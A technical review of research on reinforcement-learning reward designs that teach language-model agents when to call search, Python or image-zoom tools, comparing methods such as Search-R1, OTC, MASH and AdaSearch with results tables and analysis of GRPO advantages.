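*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used way to train a model to search. The prompt tells the model to reason first, to search as many times as it wants if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and to answer directly if it needs nothing more. When the model writes a query, the application pauses generation, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds them to the context and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit on its number of actions.

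Jin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format or for good intermediate steps. They also excluded the retrieved passages from the update, so the model was trained only on text it had written. This exclusion raised average accuracy across seven sets of questions from 34.3% to 43.1%.

This training method works well when judged by final answers. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 43.1%, compared with 27.6% for the same model after reinforcement learning without search. Several other projects have trained search agents using only outcome-based rewards, according to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025).

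The prompt asks the model to search only when it lacks knowledge, but the reward never checks whether it did. Jin and colleagues found that the number of searches rose during training. Wang and colleagues later repeated the training with two model sizes and with both PPO and GRPO, and counted the searches per question on two of the test sets. Natural Questions, unlike HotpotQA, consists mostly of questions about a single fact:

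| Model and training method | Natural Questions: searches | Natural Questions: accuracy | HotpotQA: searches | HotpotQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 1.74 | 40.3% | 1.72 | 27.9% |
| 3B, GRPO | 1.43 | 40.4% | 1.80 | 31.2% |
| 7B, PPO | 3.28 | 44.9% | 3.74 | 38.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 1.70 | 39.9% | 2.11 | 34.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models may rely on tools too much unless penalised for it. The 7B model searched more than the 3B model, although it presumably knows more. But the training method made about as much difference as model size, and under GRPO the two models were fairly close. The 7B model searched nearly twice as often with PPO as with GRPO, with the same reward. Its accuracy was also 4 to 5 points higher with PPO, so some of the additional searches may have helped, or PPO may have trained it better. These look like single runs, so small differences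 are hard to interpret. The large differences are consistent with a reward that mostly doesn't determine how often the model searches.

### More calls during maths training

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tracked how often models called a Python interpreter while training on competition maths. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, first imitated examples of tool use and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They could make up to 16 calls per problem. On AIME problems, the 7B model's average rose from 2.2 calls to 6.8. The 3B model's calls rose especially quickly.

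To judge whether this was excessive, the paper calculated an upper limit on useful calls from the largest numbers of calls in correct attempts each model made before reinforcement learning. The trained models consistently exceeded this limit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the limit doesn't account for problems that only the trained model can solve, which may need more calls.

A second experiment changed the reward. Starting from the models that had already been through reinforcement learning, the paper continued training with 0.05 subtracted from the reward for each call in a correct attempt. On a problem like 12 + 7, attempts with no calls now come out ahead, so the model finally has a reason to skip the calculator. These are the accuracies with Python available, with the average number of calls in brackets:

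| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before tool training | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, outcome and calls | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, before tool training | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
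| 32B, outcome and calls | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Counting calls in the reward cut them by 66.7% for the 7B model and, by the paper's figures, 60.7% for the 32B model. Averaged over the three tests, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.6 for the 32B model. (The paper's text gives a rise of 0.9, but its scores average out at 0.6.)

The clearest evidence of wasted calls is on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, where the 7B model went from 2.2 calls to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME problems, the same model's score fell by 4.2 points when its calls halved. That set has only 30 problems, so the drop is little more than one problem and could be either chance or the first sign of underuse.

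The 32B model is also a partial exception to the claim that outcome-only rewards lead to more calls. After imitation and outcome-only training, it made half as many calls as before on GSM8K, but two to three times as many on AIME. This roughly matches what the argument for on-policy training predicts, which is fewer calls where the model is reliable and more where it isn't. However, the table doesn't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. The recipe also doesn't reliably produce this pattern, since ReTool-32B, a model of the same size trained the same way, averaged 2.5 calls on the same grade-school problems.

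### Gains and harms from a zoom tool

Accuracy may rise after tool training because the model uses the tool better or because it answers better without it. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by testing models with and without the tool throughout training. The models answer questions about detailed images and can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL, which did, on about 15,000 questions using GRPO with an outcome-only reward.

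Making a tool available can change the result on a question in four ways:

| | Model calls the tool | Model doesn't call the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right when it is available | Call gain | Schema gain |
| Right without the tool, wrong when it is available | Call harm | Schema harm |

The tool changes accuracy by the two gains minus the two harms. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's reply that it could only provide weather information was a schema harm, meaning one caused by the tool's description in the prompt.

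Ma and colleagues split each term further. Call harm, for example, is the share of questions that the model gets right unaided, times the chance that it calls the tool on those questions, times the chance that its answer is then wrong. The last factor changed the most:

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before → after training | Qwen3-VL, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
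| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Calls on questions it got wrong unaided: now right | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Calls on questions it got right unaided: now wrong | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

Before training, access to the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by about 6 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 2 points, mainly because the tool no longer caused errors on questions the model could answer correctly without it. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's benefit fell from 8 points to 5 as the model became less reliant on it. By Ma and colleagues' measure, changes in the tool's effect made up only 30% of the total change over training for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest was improvement that also appeared without the tool.

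Correction rates stay flat partly because the questions that a model still gets wrong late in training are the hardest. To check this, Ma and colleagues tracked the questions that each model had failed at the start. Calls corrected a growing share of them, but became hardly more effective on questions that the model still couldn't answer unaided.

Qwen2.5-VL also often failed to call the tool when it should have, even though calls carried no penalty. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions from three of the tests. The model had answered all of them wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also with the tool available. It called the tool on 99 of these questions. The researchers labelled a sample of 100 of the other 271 by hand and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82. In the 99 cases where it did call, it cropped the wrong area 52 times, and another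 37 times it cropped the right area but still gave the wrong answer.

An outcome-only reward therefore doesn't always make a model call its tool constantly, probably because *q* depends on how well the model uses the tool. When training began, four in ten of Qwen2.5-VL's calls on questions it could answer alone turned a right answer into a wrong one, so answering those questions directly earned more reward on average. If that made the model more reluctant to call the tool in general, it would also have had fewer chances to learn to use it on harder questions.

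Ma and colleagues then compared three versions of the training: one with no tool, one with the outcome-only reward, and one that added a bonus of 0.1 when the model called the tool and answered correctly. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling it even when it was later available, so both call gain and call harm fell close to zero. The outcome-only reward kept some of the gain while reducing the harm. The bonus increased both gain and harm, because the model called more often both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't. The rate at which calls corrected wrong answers improved only modestly. For Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, all three versions gave similar results.

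### Does tool use weaken unaided ability?

Wang and colleagues claim that needless tool calls hold back a model's own abilities. They call this cognitive offloading, the term psychologists use when people rely on notes or calculators instead of memory and mental effort. Their evidence is that Search-R1 searches repeatedly even on questions the model could answer without searching, and that models trained to make fewer calls remain about as accurate. But a model that had learned to search unnecessarily, without losing any ability, would produce the same results.

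Testing directly whether training with a tool weakens a model's own ability requires removing the tool. In the zoom study, unaided accuracy rose by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 16 for Qwen3-VL during training with the tool, so neither lost ability overall. The more important comparison is with training runs that had no tool, because the models might have improved more without it. Those runs ended with unaided accuracies of 64.4% and 67.8%, against 63.6% and 68.1% for the runs with the tool. Averaged over all of training, the two kinds of run differed by less than 2 points. For this tool, at least, offloading had little or no effect on what the models could do alone.

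The evidence from maths is less reassuring. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tested two ReTool models, and the Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes that the recipe starts from, without Python. Combining its easy and hard groups, weighted by size, gives these unaided accuracies:

| | GSM8K, original → tool-trained | AIME, original → tool-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.6% → 85.8% | 15.6% → 3.7% |
| 32B | 95.4% → 94.9% | 16.0% → 17.6% |

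The 7B model did much worse without Python after tool training, while the 32B model hardly changed. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the loss, because the models had also imitated worked solutions that use Python, and a model trained on those may try to write code even when nothing can run it. There was no matching run without the tool to compare against. The 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K with Python was about 82% in this test and 92% elsewhere in the paper, so the test may also have suited it poorly.

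Offloading is also more plausible for Python than for a zoom tool. After enlarging part of an image, a model still has to recognise what it sees and work out the answer. Python can carry out whole steps of a solution, so a model that always uses it gets less practice at those steps. Search could similarly give a model less practice at recalling facts. When Jin and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned 7B model by reinforcement learning without search, its average accuracy rose from 18.1% to 27.1%. Some of that increase probably came from learning to phrase answers in the form exact matching requires. Testing their search-trained models with search switched off would show whether they had improved as much.

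### Ability, estimate and habit

Training can change how well a model answers alone, how well it thinks it can, and how readily it calls a tool or delegates. If a model uses tools or delegates more after training, it may have become worse at answering alone, it may think it has become worse, or it may do so more often regardless of its ability.

A model's ability and its habit of calling tools can change separately. When Qwen2.5-VL trained without the zoom tool, its unaided accuracy rose by 16 points and it almost stopped calling the tool. The bonus made it call the tool more often but did little to improve its choice of when to call. When calls were penalised, the 7B maths model made 86% fewer of them on grade-school problems. That drop is too large to attribute to a sudden improvement in arithmetic, since the model's accuracy with Python barely changed.

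None of these experiments measured the models' estimates of their own ability, which on-policy training is supposed to improve. Ability changes during training, so an accurate estimate can become wrong if it isn't updated. Qwen2.5-VL's unaided accuracy rose by 15 points, so at least 15% of the test questions went from wrong to right. If the model's estimate still reflected its earlier performance, it would be too low, and the model would call tools too often. The 7B maths model appears to have become worse at solving AIME problems unaided, so an outdated estimate would be too high and lead to too few calls.

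To find out whether the estimate improves, researchers would have to measure each model's unaided success rate at several points in training and compare it with the model's current confidence, or with a probe trained on current results. They would also have to check whether calls follow *p* among questions that look alike. The 32B model's pattern of fewer calls on GSM8K and more on AIME could come from a good estimate of its own ability. It could also come from learning that competition problems need Python and shopping word problems don't, because the two sets are easy to tell apart by their wording. If the model had learned something about itself, it would also call more often on the few grade-school problems it tends to get wrong.

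## Charging the model for each call

A developer can subtract an amount *c* from the training reward for every call the model makes. The policy with the highest reward is then the cost rule, which calls exactly when *q* − *p* exceeds *c*.

With *q* = 0.90 and a penalty of 0.05, a model can get the full reward only by separating questions where its success rate is above 0.85 from questions where it is below. The penalty therefore rewards a policy that tracks *p*, at least near the threshold.

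*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves a version of this rule for an agent that answers questions about streaming video and can zoom in, look back or wait. In this version, the reward can also subtract η for a wrong answer. This makes a call easier to justify, because the gain in accuracy only has to exceed *c*/(1 + η).

### How GRPO changes the price

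The threshold rule concerns average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose a model attempts 12 + 7 eight times, calling the calculator once in four attempts and answering directly in the other four. All eight answers are right, so with a penalty of 0.05 per call, the attempts with a call get a reward of 0.95 and the direct answers get 1.00. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, which gives the attempts with a call an advantage of −1 and the direct answers +1. Penalties of 0.005 and 0.5 give almost exactly the same advantages. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for any small extra reward in a group whose answers otherwise score the same.

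On a harder question, all four calls might be right but only two of the four direct answers:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage, *c* = 0.05 | Advantage, *c* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, right (four) | 1 − *c* | +0.54 | +0.57 |
| Direct, right (two) | 1 | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Direct, wrong (two) | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With the larger penalty, the average advantage is +0.54 for calling and −0.54 for answering directly, so the update favours calling, as it should. But each lucky direct answer gets the largest advantage in the group. The penalty also has little effect here, since it makes the advantage of a correct direct answer only 0.12 higher than that of a correct call, compared with 2 when all eight attempts were right. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the variation in accuracy overwhelming a mild penalty.

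Together, the two kinds of group lower the threshold of *p* below which the updates favour calling. Suppose that the tool is always right and the eight attempts always split evenly between calling and answering directly. With a penalty of 0.05, calling earns more reward on average whenever *p* is below 0.95, but the updates, averaged over every possible outcome, favour it only when *p* is below about 0.74. Cutting the penalty to 0.005 raises the threshold only to about 0.75, because the groups in which every attempt is right still push at full strength against calling. Such groups are rarer when there are more attempts, so with 16 attempts and the smaller penalty the threshold is about 0.84. If only one of the eight attempts answers directly, the threshold is 0.5 whatever the penalty. A model trained this way would tend to underuse its tool on questions that it gets right four times in five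 without it, and reducing the penalty would hardly help.

Penalising calls in every attempt also causes a problem when all eight attempts fail. Attempts with a call earn −0.05 and direct answers earn 0, so the model learns not to call on questions it can't answer. If all eight attempts make exactly one call, the penalty is the same for all of them and subtracting the mean removes it, so the update doesn't favour a direct answer. Similarly, if the model has stopped calling altogether, the update can't favour calling, because none of the attempts can show where a call would have helped.

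One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), does this, which keeps the advantages in proportion to the penalty for each call. Researchers disagree about how well it works when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model with one reward for correct tool calls and another for correct format. The model never produced the right format with Dr. GRPO, but did so 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 81% when each reward was normalised separately. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studied rewards for predicting what happens next, found that separate normalisation did worse and recommends subtracting only the mean.

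*Act Wisely* also separates the rewards. It computes one advantage for correctness over all attempts and another for economy over only the correct attempts, and gives economy a weight of 0.15. On 12 + 7, the calls would then get −0.15 instead of −1, and this number would change with the weight. At 0.15, a vision model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.4 to 3.1 points higher on three image tests than at zero. At 0.20, most or all of the gain disappeared. In one comparison, the share of tasks with a call fell from 98% to 2%.

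### Discounting correct answers

Wang and colleagues multiply instead of subtracting. Their method, OTC, gives a wrong answer nothing and multiplies the reward for a correct one by a factor that depends on the number of calls, *m*. In the version for PPO, the factor is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m + L}\right)$$

where *L* is a constant that they set to the maximum number of calls. With *L* = 4, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four. A single search is therefore worthwhile when 0.87*q* is greater than *p*.

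Multiplying avoids the problem with groups in which every attempt fails, because every attempt then receives zero. It also penalizes searches less on hard questions. If a search raises the chance of success from 2% to 10%, subtracting 0.13 for the search lowers the expected reward from 0.02 to −0.03, while multiplying by 0.87 raises it to 0.087. When Wang and colleagues tried adding the two rewards instead, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

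The version for GRPO compares *m* with *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far at the same question:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 1 & m = n = 0 \\ \cos\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m + L}\right) & n = 0,\ m > 0 \\ \sin\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m + n}\right) & n > 0 \end{cases}$$

If the model has never answered the question correctly without searching, it gets the full reward for using one search and 0.87 for using two. After one correct direct answer, even a lucky one, every search lowers the reward. This adapts the penalty to each question, but it uses the model's record crudely, because a question with *p* = 0.05 can end up with the same *n* as one with *p* = 1.

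Wang and colleagues judge the result by tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. These are the averages before and after adding the discount, with search for the first four rows and a Python interpreter for the last two:

| Model and method | Test | Calls per question | Accuracy | Test | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% | HotpotQA | 1.72 → 1.03 | 27.9% → 26.0% |
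| 3B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% | HotpotQA | 1.80 → 1.39 | 31.2% → 36.5% |
| 7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% | HotpotQA | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% | HotpotQA | 2.11 → 1.01 | 34.1% → 36.6% |
| 1.5B maths, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 2.2 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% | AIME 2025 | 2.3 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |
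| 7B maths, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% | AIME 2025 | 2.1 → 0.8 | 26.7% → 23.3% |

The largest gain in productivity was on Natural Questions, where the 7B model trained with PPO went from 0.136 to 0.429 correct answers per search, a rise of 215%. It made less than a third as many searches and was about as accurate. The 3B model trained with PPO lost nearly 5 points of accuracy on the same test. The abstract of the conference version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, accordingly says accuracy holds up best in the larger models. It also replaces the claim that needless calls hinder a model's own reasoning with the weaker claim that they may shift reliance towards tools.

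Productivity doesn't measure whether the model searched on the right questions. A model that answered 27% of questions correctly and searched on one in a hundred would score 27, more than sixty times the best search result in the table. On Natural Questions, all four averages are within 0.04 of one search per question, which suggests that the models learned to drop repeat searches but still searched on nearly every question. On other test sets, there are signs that the models chose when to search. On TriviaQA, the 7B model trained with GRPO averaged only 0.43 searches per question and got 59.7% right, while the undiscounted model averaged 1.70 and got 57.8% right.

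### A search as an admission of not knowing

In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2026) teach a model to abstain by training it with a reward that penalizes each search. They then remove the search engine and count any attempt to search as declining to answer. They prove that the best policy under such a reward answers directly only if its unaided accuracy is higher than the best reward it could expect from searching. An attempt to search is then a sign that the model's chance of being right unaided is below that level.

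They trained a 3B model on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. One of their rewards is a strict form of OTC. If any of the 16 attempts at a question is right without searching, every attempt that searched gets zero reward. This is very harsh. If *p*, the chance that a direct answer is right, is 0.10 and half the attempts answer directly, at least one of those eight is right 57% of the time, and every attempt that searched then gets zero.

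Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 1,000 examples per dataset in which the number of searches, from zero to two, was chosen at random. About 35% of their answers were wrong, and the number of searches had nothing to do with what the model knew. This warm start was there to make the model try different numbers of searches. The table gives accuracy, with searches per question in brackets:

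| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 26.0% (0) | 26.5% (0) | 9.2% (0) |
| Search, no penalty | 57.3% (1.00) | 56.3% (3.00) | 45.4% (2.98) |
| OTC | 58.9% (1.00) | 44.8% (0.81) | 39.6% (1.57) |
| OTC, warm start | 59.8% (1.00) | 55.4% (1.14) | 46.0% (1.60) |
| Strict OTC, warm start | 56.4% (0.64) | 53.3% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.64) |
| Strict OTC, no warm start | 52.4% (0.49) | 27.0% (0) | 10.4% (0) |

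On Natural Questions, ordinary OTC searched exactly once on every question. The warm start barely changed this, and the model answered 36% of the questions directly only under the strict reward. Without the warm start, the strict reward made the model stop searching entirely on both multi-fact datasets, and accuracy fell to about that of a model without search. Gul and colleagues also tried replacing the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer. Within 50 steps, every run converged on always asking the helper, even under the strict reward, although answering known questions directly would have earned more. They attribute this to how easily the model learns during training that always asking works.

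For abstention, they compared MASH with methods built for the purpose. Two of these, fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), need labels showing which questions the model can answer, which took ten attempts per question. A third used reinforcement learning with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Each cell gives Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second:

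| Method | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of questions answered | Abstained where the untrained model is never right | Abstained where it is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict MASH | 20.9% / 17.3% | 57.4% / 59.9% | 85% / 91% | 19% / 31% |
| DPO | 22.3% / 19.9% | 56.2% / 53.1% | 85% / 86% | 13% / 12% |
| Fine-tuning on several samples | 14.7% / 12.9% | 54.8% / 53.8% | 88% / 89% | 36% / 32% |
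| OTC | 0% / 12.6% | – / 64.5% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 54% |
| Reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 0% / 0% | – / – | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Strict MASH did about as well as DPO on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA its answers were right more often than DPO's, but it gave fewer of them and abstained on 31% of the questions that the untrained model always gets right. DPO is therefore better at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't, but it needs the labels. The advantage of MASH is that the same model can search when a search engine is available, and then gets 53.3% of HotpotQA right. With the reward that gave −1 for wrong answers, the model learned within 25 steps to abstain every time, probably because answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and this model was usually wrong.

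The warm-started model provides good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to tell never-right questions from always-right ones. On Natural Questions, the warm-started model abstained only 1.6 percentage points more often on the never-right questions. After training with the strict reward, the gap was 66 points. But the comparison leaves out all the questions that the untrained model gets right only some of the time, where a good estimate of *p* matters most.

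### Search penalties for questions about images

In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B vision model that could search the web by image or by text, at most twice per question. A correct, properly formatted answer received a reward of 1.00 without a search and 0.91 with one or two. A wrong but properly formatted answer received 0.10. Searching therefore raises the expected reward when *p*, the chance of answering correctly without searching, is below 0.9*q*, where *q* is the chance with searching.

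The choice of training questions mattered as much as the penalty. Wu, Deng and colleagues first trained a model on all their questions and had it attempt each one eight times. They called a question search-free if any attempt succeeded without a search, and built a training set of about 1,600 search-free questions and 3,400 that needed a search. When they removed either the penalty or this balancing, the model soon used nearly 100% of its allowed searches. With both, it used 67% on average over five tests, ranging from 43% on one set of factual questions to 89% on a set built from recent news. Its accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 51.6% for the untrained model when it had to make both searches. The trained model was also more accurate than the untrained one when both had to search every time, so part of that gain came from better searching.

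Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, copied this penalty and compared it with other rewards, using the same base model and their own 6,549 training questions. Their preferred reward adds a bonus when the model's choice to search or not matches a label, which they set by checking whether the base model could answer the question in any of eight unaided attempts. The table gives accuracy, with the share of questions on which the model called a tool in brackets:

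| Reward | Average of five tests | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | MMSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 52.6% (100%) | 58.5% (99%) | 32.3% (100%) | 58.5% (100%) |
| Penalty for searching | 47.7% (82%) | 54.7% (63%) | 29.1% (88%) | 48.2% (91%) |
| Bonus for any search | 48.8% (100%) | 56.7% (98%) | 31.2% (100%) | 46.8% (100%) |
| Bonus for matching the label | 52.8% (89%) | 58.6% (75%) | 32.5% (94%) | 55.2% (97%) |

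The penalty made the model search less on every test, including LiveVQA and MMSearch, which rely on recent events. Yan, Wang and colleagues call the result "tool-shy" and argue that the penalty contradicts itself because it applies even when a question needs a search. This overstates the problem, since a correct answer after a search still gets nine times the reward of a wrong one. The best policy under this reward would search on all such questions, but training did not produce that policy.

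Missed searches probably don't account for the whole loss of accuracy either. On MMSearch, the penalised model searched on 5.5% fewer of the questions than the label-matched one but got 7 points fewer right. Raising the weight of the label bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 cut average accuracy by 3.3 points while hardly changing how often the model searched, so differences of a few points between these runs can have causes other than search frequency. Rewarding every search kept the model searching constantly and made it less accurate than rewarding correct answers alone, presumably because even a useless search earned the bonus.

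### Fewer calls or better choices

Almost any penalty on tool calls lowers their number. On genomics questions, *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) reduced the average from 2.19 tools per question to 1.19 by penalizing redundant ones, with slightly higher peak accuracy than without the penalty. But a model that skipped calls at random would also make fewer of them, so comparing against such a model helps show whether a penalty has taught the model to tell useful calls from unnecessary ones.

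The strict version of MASH passes this test on Natural Questions, where it skipped the search on 36% of questions. If it had chosen those questions at random, it would have got about 26% of them right, like the model trained without search, and about 60% of the rest, like the model that always searched. Its overall score would then have been 47.5%, but it scored 56.4%.

The penalised model in *ProMMSearchAgent* did barely better than skipping searches at random. It scored 47.7%, while random skipping at the same rate would average about 47%, an estimate that combines the base model's unaided accuracy with that of the model that always searched. The model rewarded for matching the labels scored 52.8%, against about 49% for random skipping. Both baselines are probably a little low, because training tends to improve unaided accuracy. The penalised model's weak result fits the view in *AdaSearch*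 (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that penalised models search too little. Tang and colleagues also report a collapse under a fixed penalty.

A penalty can teach a model to tell when it needs a tool only if training keeps producing both direct answers and calls on the same questions, and if those questions include some the model can answer alone and some it can't. The warm start in MASH provided the mix of attempts, and the balanced data in *MMSearch-R1* provided the mix of questions. Without both, a mild penalty tends to remove the second and third searches and leave the first, and a harsh one can remove them all. The penalty also has to suit the tool, since even a model that knows exactly when it needs help will skip useful calls if the penalty is larger than the call's actual burden on the user.

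Even a penalty aimed at easy questions can fail to stop a model from calling tools on them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that uniform penalties discourage useful calls on hard questions. They therefore reduce the penalty as the share of failed attempts rises, and they forbid tools in at least two of every 16 attempts. On questions that combine several facts, a 7B model trained this way averaged 2.08 calls, down from 2.87 with ordinary GRPO, and gave more correct answers. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, it still made 1.01 calls per problem, down from 1.08, although the untrained model solved 90% of them without tools. It called Python about as often on competition maths. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues produce the tool-free attempts by adding a ban on tools to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer directly only when it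 sees the ban.

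## Training on what the model can do unaided

A per-call penalty is the same whether or not the model could have answered alone. To find out whether it could, a developer can first have the model attempt each training question several times without tools. The share of correct attempts is an estimate of *p*. If the share is high enough, the developer labels the question "answer alone", and otherwise "call the tool". Training then rewards choices that match the label.

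Like any fixed threshold on *p*, the label ignores how much the tool would help. A question that no search could answer still gets the label "call the tool", because the model fails it unaided.

Like a penalty, the method needs a mix of training questions that the model can and can't answer unaided. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train research agents, lists as one requirement for training tasks that a model can't solve them from memory alone. Such tasks are good practice for searching, but nearly all of them would get the same label.

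### Separating the decision from the answer

In AdaSearch, the method of Lin and colleagues, the model first learns to answer questions and only afterwards learns to decide whether to search.

In the first stage, the model practises each question under two prompts. It makes ten attempts with a prompt that asks it to reason from memory, and five with one that allows up to three searches. As in Search-R1, the reward depends only on the final answer. GRPO compares the ten memory attempts only with one another, and does the same for the five search attempts. Searching therefore can't displace direct answers, even on questions where it succeeds far more often.

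After this stage, the model attempts the training questions again from memory. If at least half of its answers to a question contain the reference answer, the label is "yes", its own knowledge is enough, and otherwise the label is "no". With a third prompt, the model then reasons about whether it knows enough and finishes with yes or no, earning a reward of 1 if it matches the label. When a user asks a question, the model makes this decision first. The application then starts afresh with either the memory prompt or the search prompt, leaving out the reasoning behind the decision.

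The training set had 8,192 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The untrained model had answered half of them correctly in at least five of ten attempts, and the other half in fewer than five.

### Scoring the decision

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model searches on the right questions, so Lin and colleagues also report a decision F1 score. Its positive class is "search not needed", which covers every question that the model answers correctly from memory. Precision is the share of skipped searches that were in fact unnecessary. Recall is the share of unnecessary searches that the model skipped. The score combines them:

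$$F1_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model could answer 30 of 100 questions without searching. It skips the search on 40 questions, including 20 of those 30. Its precision is 20/40, or 0.50, and its recall is 20/30, or 0.67. Its decision F1 is therefore 0.57, which would appear in the paper as 57.

Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with Search-R1 and with three methods that change the reward. The simplest subtracts 0.05 per search from the reward for a correct answer, much as OTC discounts it. IKEA, an earlier method, gives a correct answer a bonus that shrinks from 0.20 with no searches to zero with three. It also gives a wrong answer 0.05 if the model searched, so that the model keeps searching on questions it can't answer. IKEA uses unaided attempts to balance its training questions between easy and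 hard, but its reward doesn't depend on labels from those attempts. The third method adds 0.5 when the model's choice of whether to search matches a label based on its attempts before any reinforcement learning.

The results below are averages over seven question sets, for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unneeded searches the model skips and the share of needed searches it makes.

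| Method | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: decision F1 | Qwen: balanced accuracy | Llama: accuracy | Llama: decision F1 | Llama: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 23.1% | 36 | 50% | 29.6% | 44 | 50% |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1 | 50.0% | 40.7% | 2.1 | 50.4% |
| Penalty per search | 33.2% | 47.3 | 69.7% | 36.2% | 53.4 | 70.2% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 47.7 | 70.3% | 37.5% | 57.0 | 73.7% |
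| Bonus for matching early labels | 34.1% | 51.3 | 74.0% | 36.6% | 55.8 | 73.5% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 76.3% | 39.0% | 60.6 | 76.9% |

AdaSearch made the best decisions with both models, but its accuracy was about 2 points below Search-R1's. Its decision F1 was higher than Search-R1's by 53.9 percentage points with Qwen and 58.5 with Llama, which the paper incorrectly describes as a "54% to 60% relative gain".

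The comparison with Search-R1 also makes the gain look larger than it is. Search-R1's decision F1 is close to zero because it searches almost every time, and the metric gives no credit for necessary searches. A model that never searches scores much higher, even though it makes no assessment of whether it can answer unaided. The paper gives such a model a decision F1 equal to its accuracy, 23.1 for Qwen and 29.6 for Llama. But its recall is 100%, so the formula gives about 36 and 44, the figures in the table. Decision F1 can even improve as answers get worse. Increasing the simple penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 per search raised Qwen's decision F1 from 47.3 to 48.7 but lowered its accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1%.

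Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure, because always searching and never searching both score 50%. AdaSearch still scores highest, beating the next best method by 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.2 for Llama. Training settings can make a larger difference. With the settings from the original IKEA work, the same Qwen model had a decision F1 of only 12.4, which Lin and colleagues attribute to too little training.

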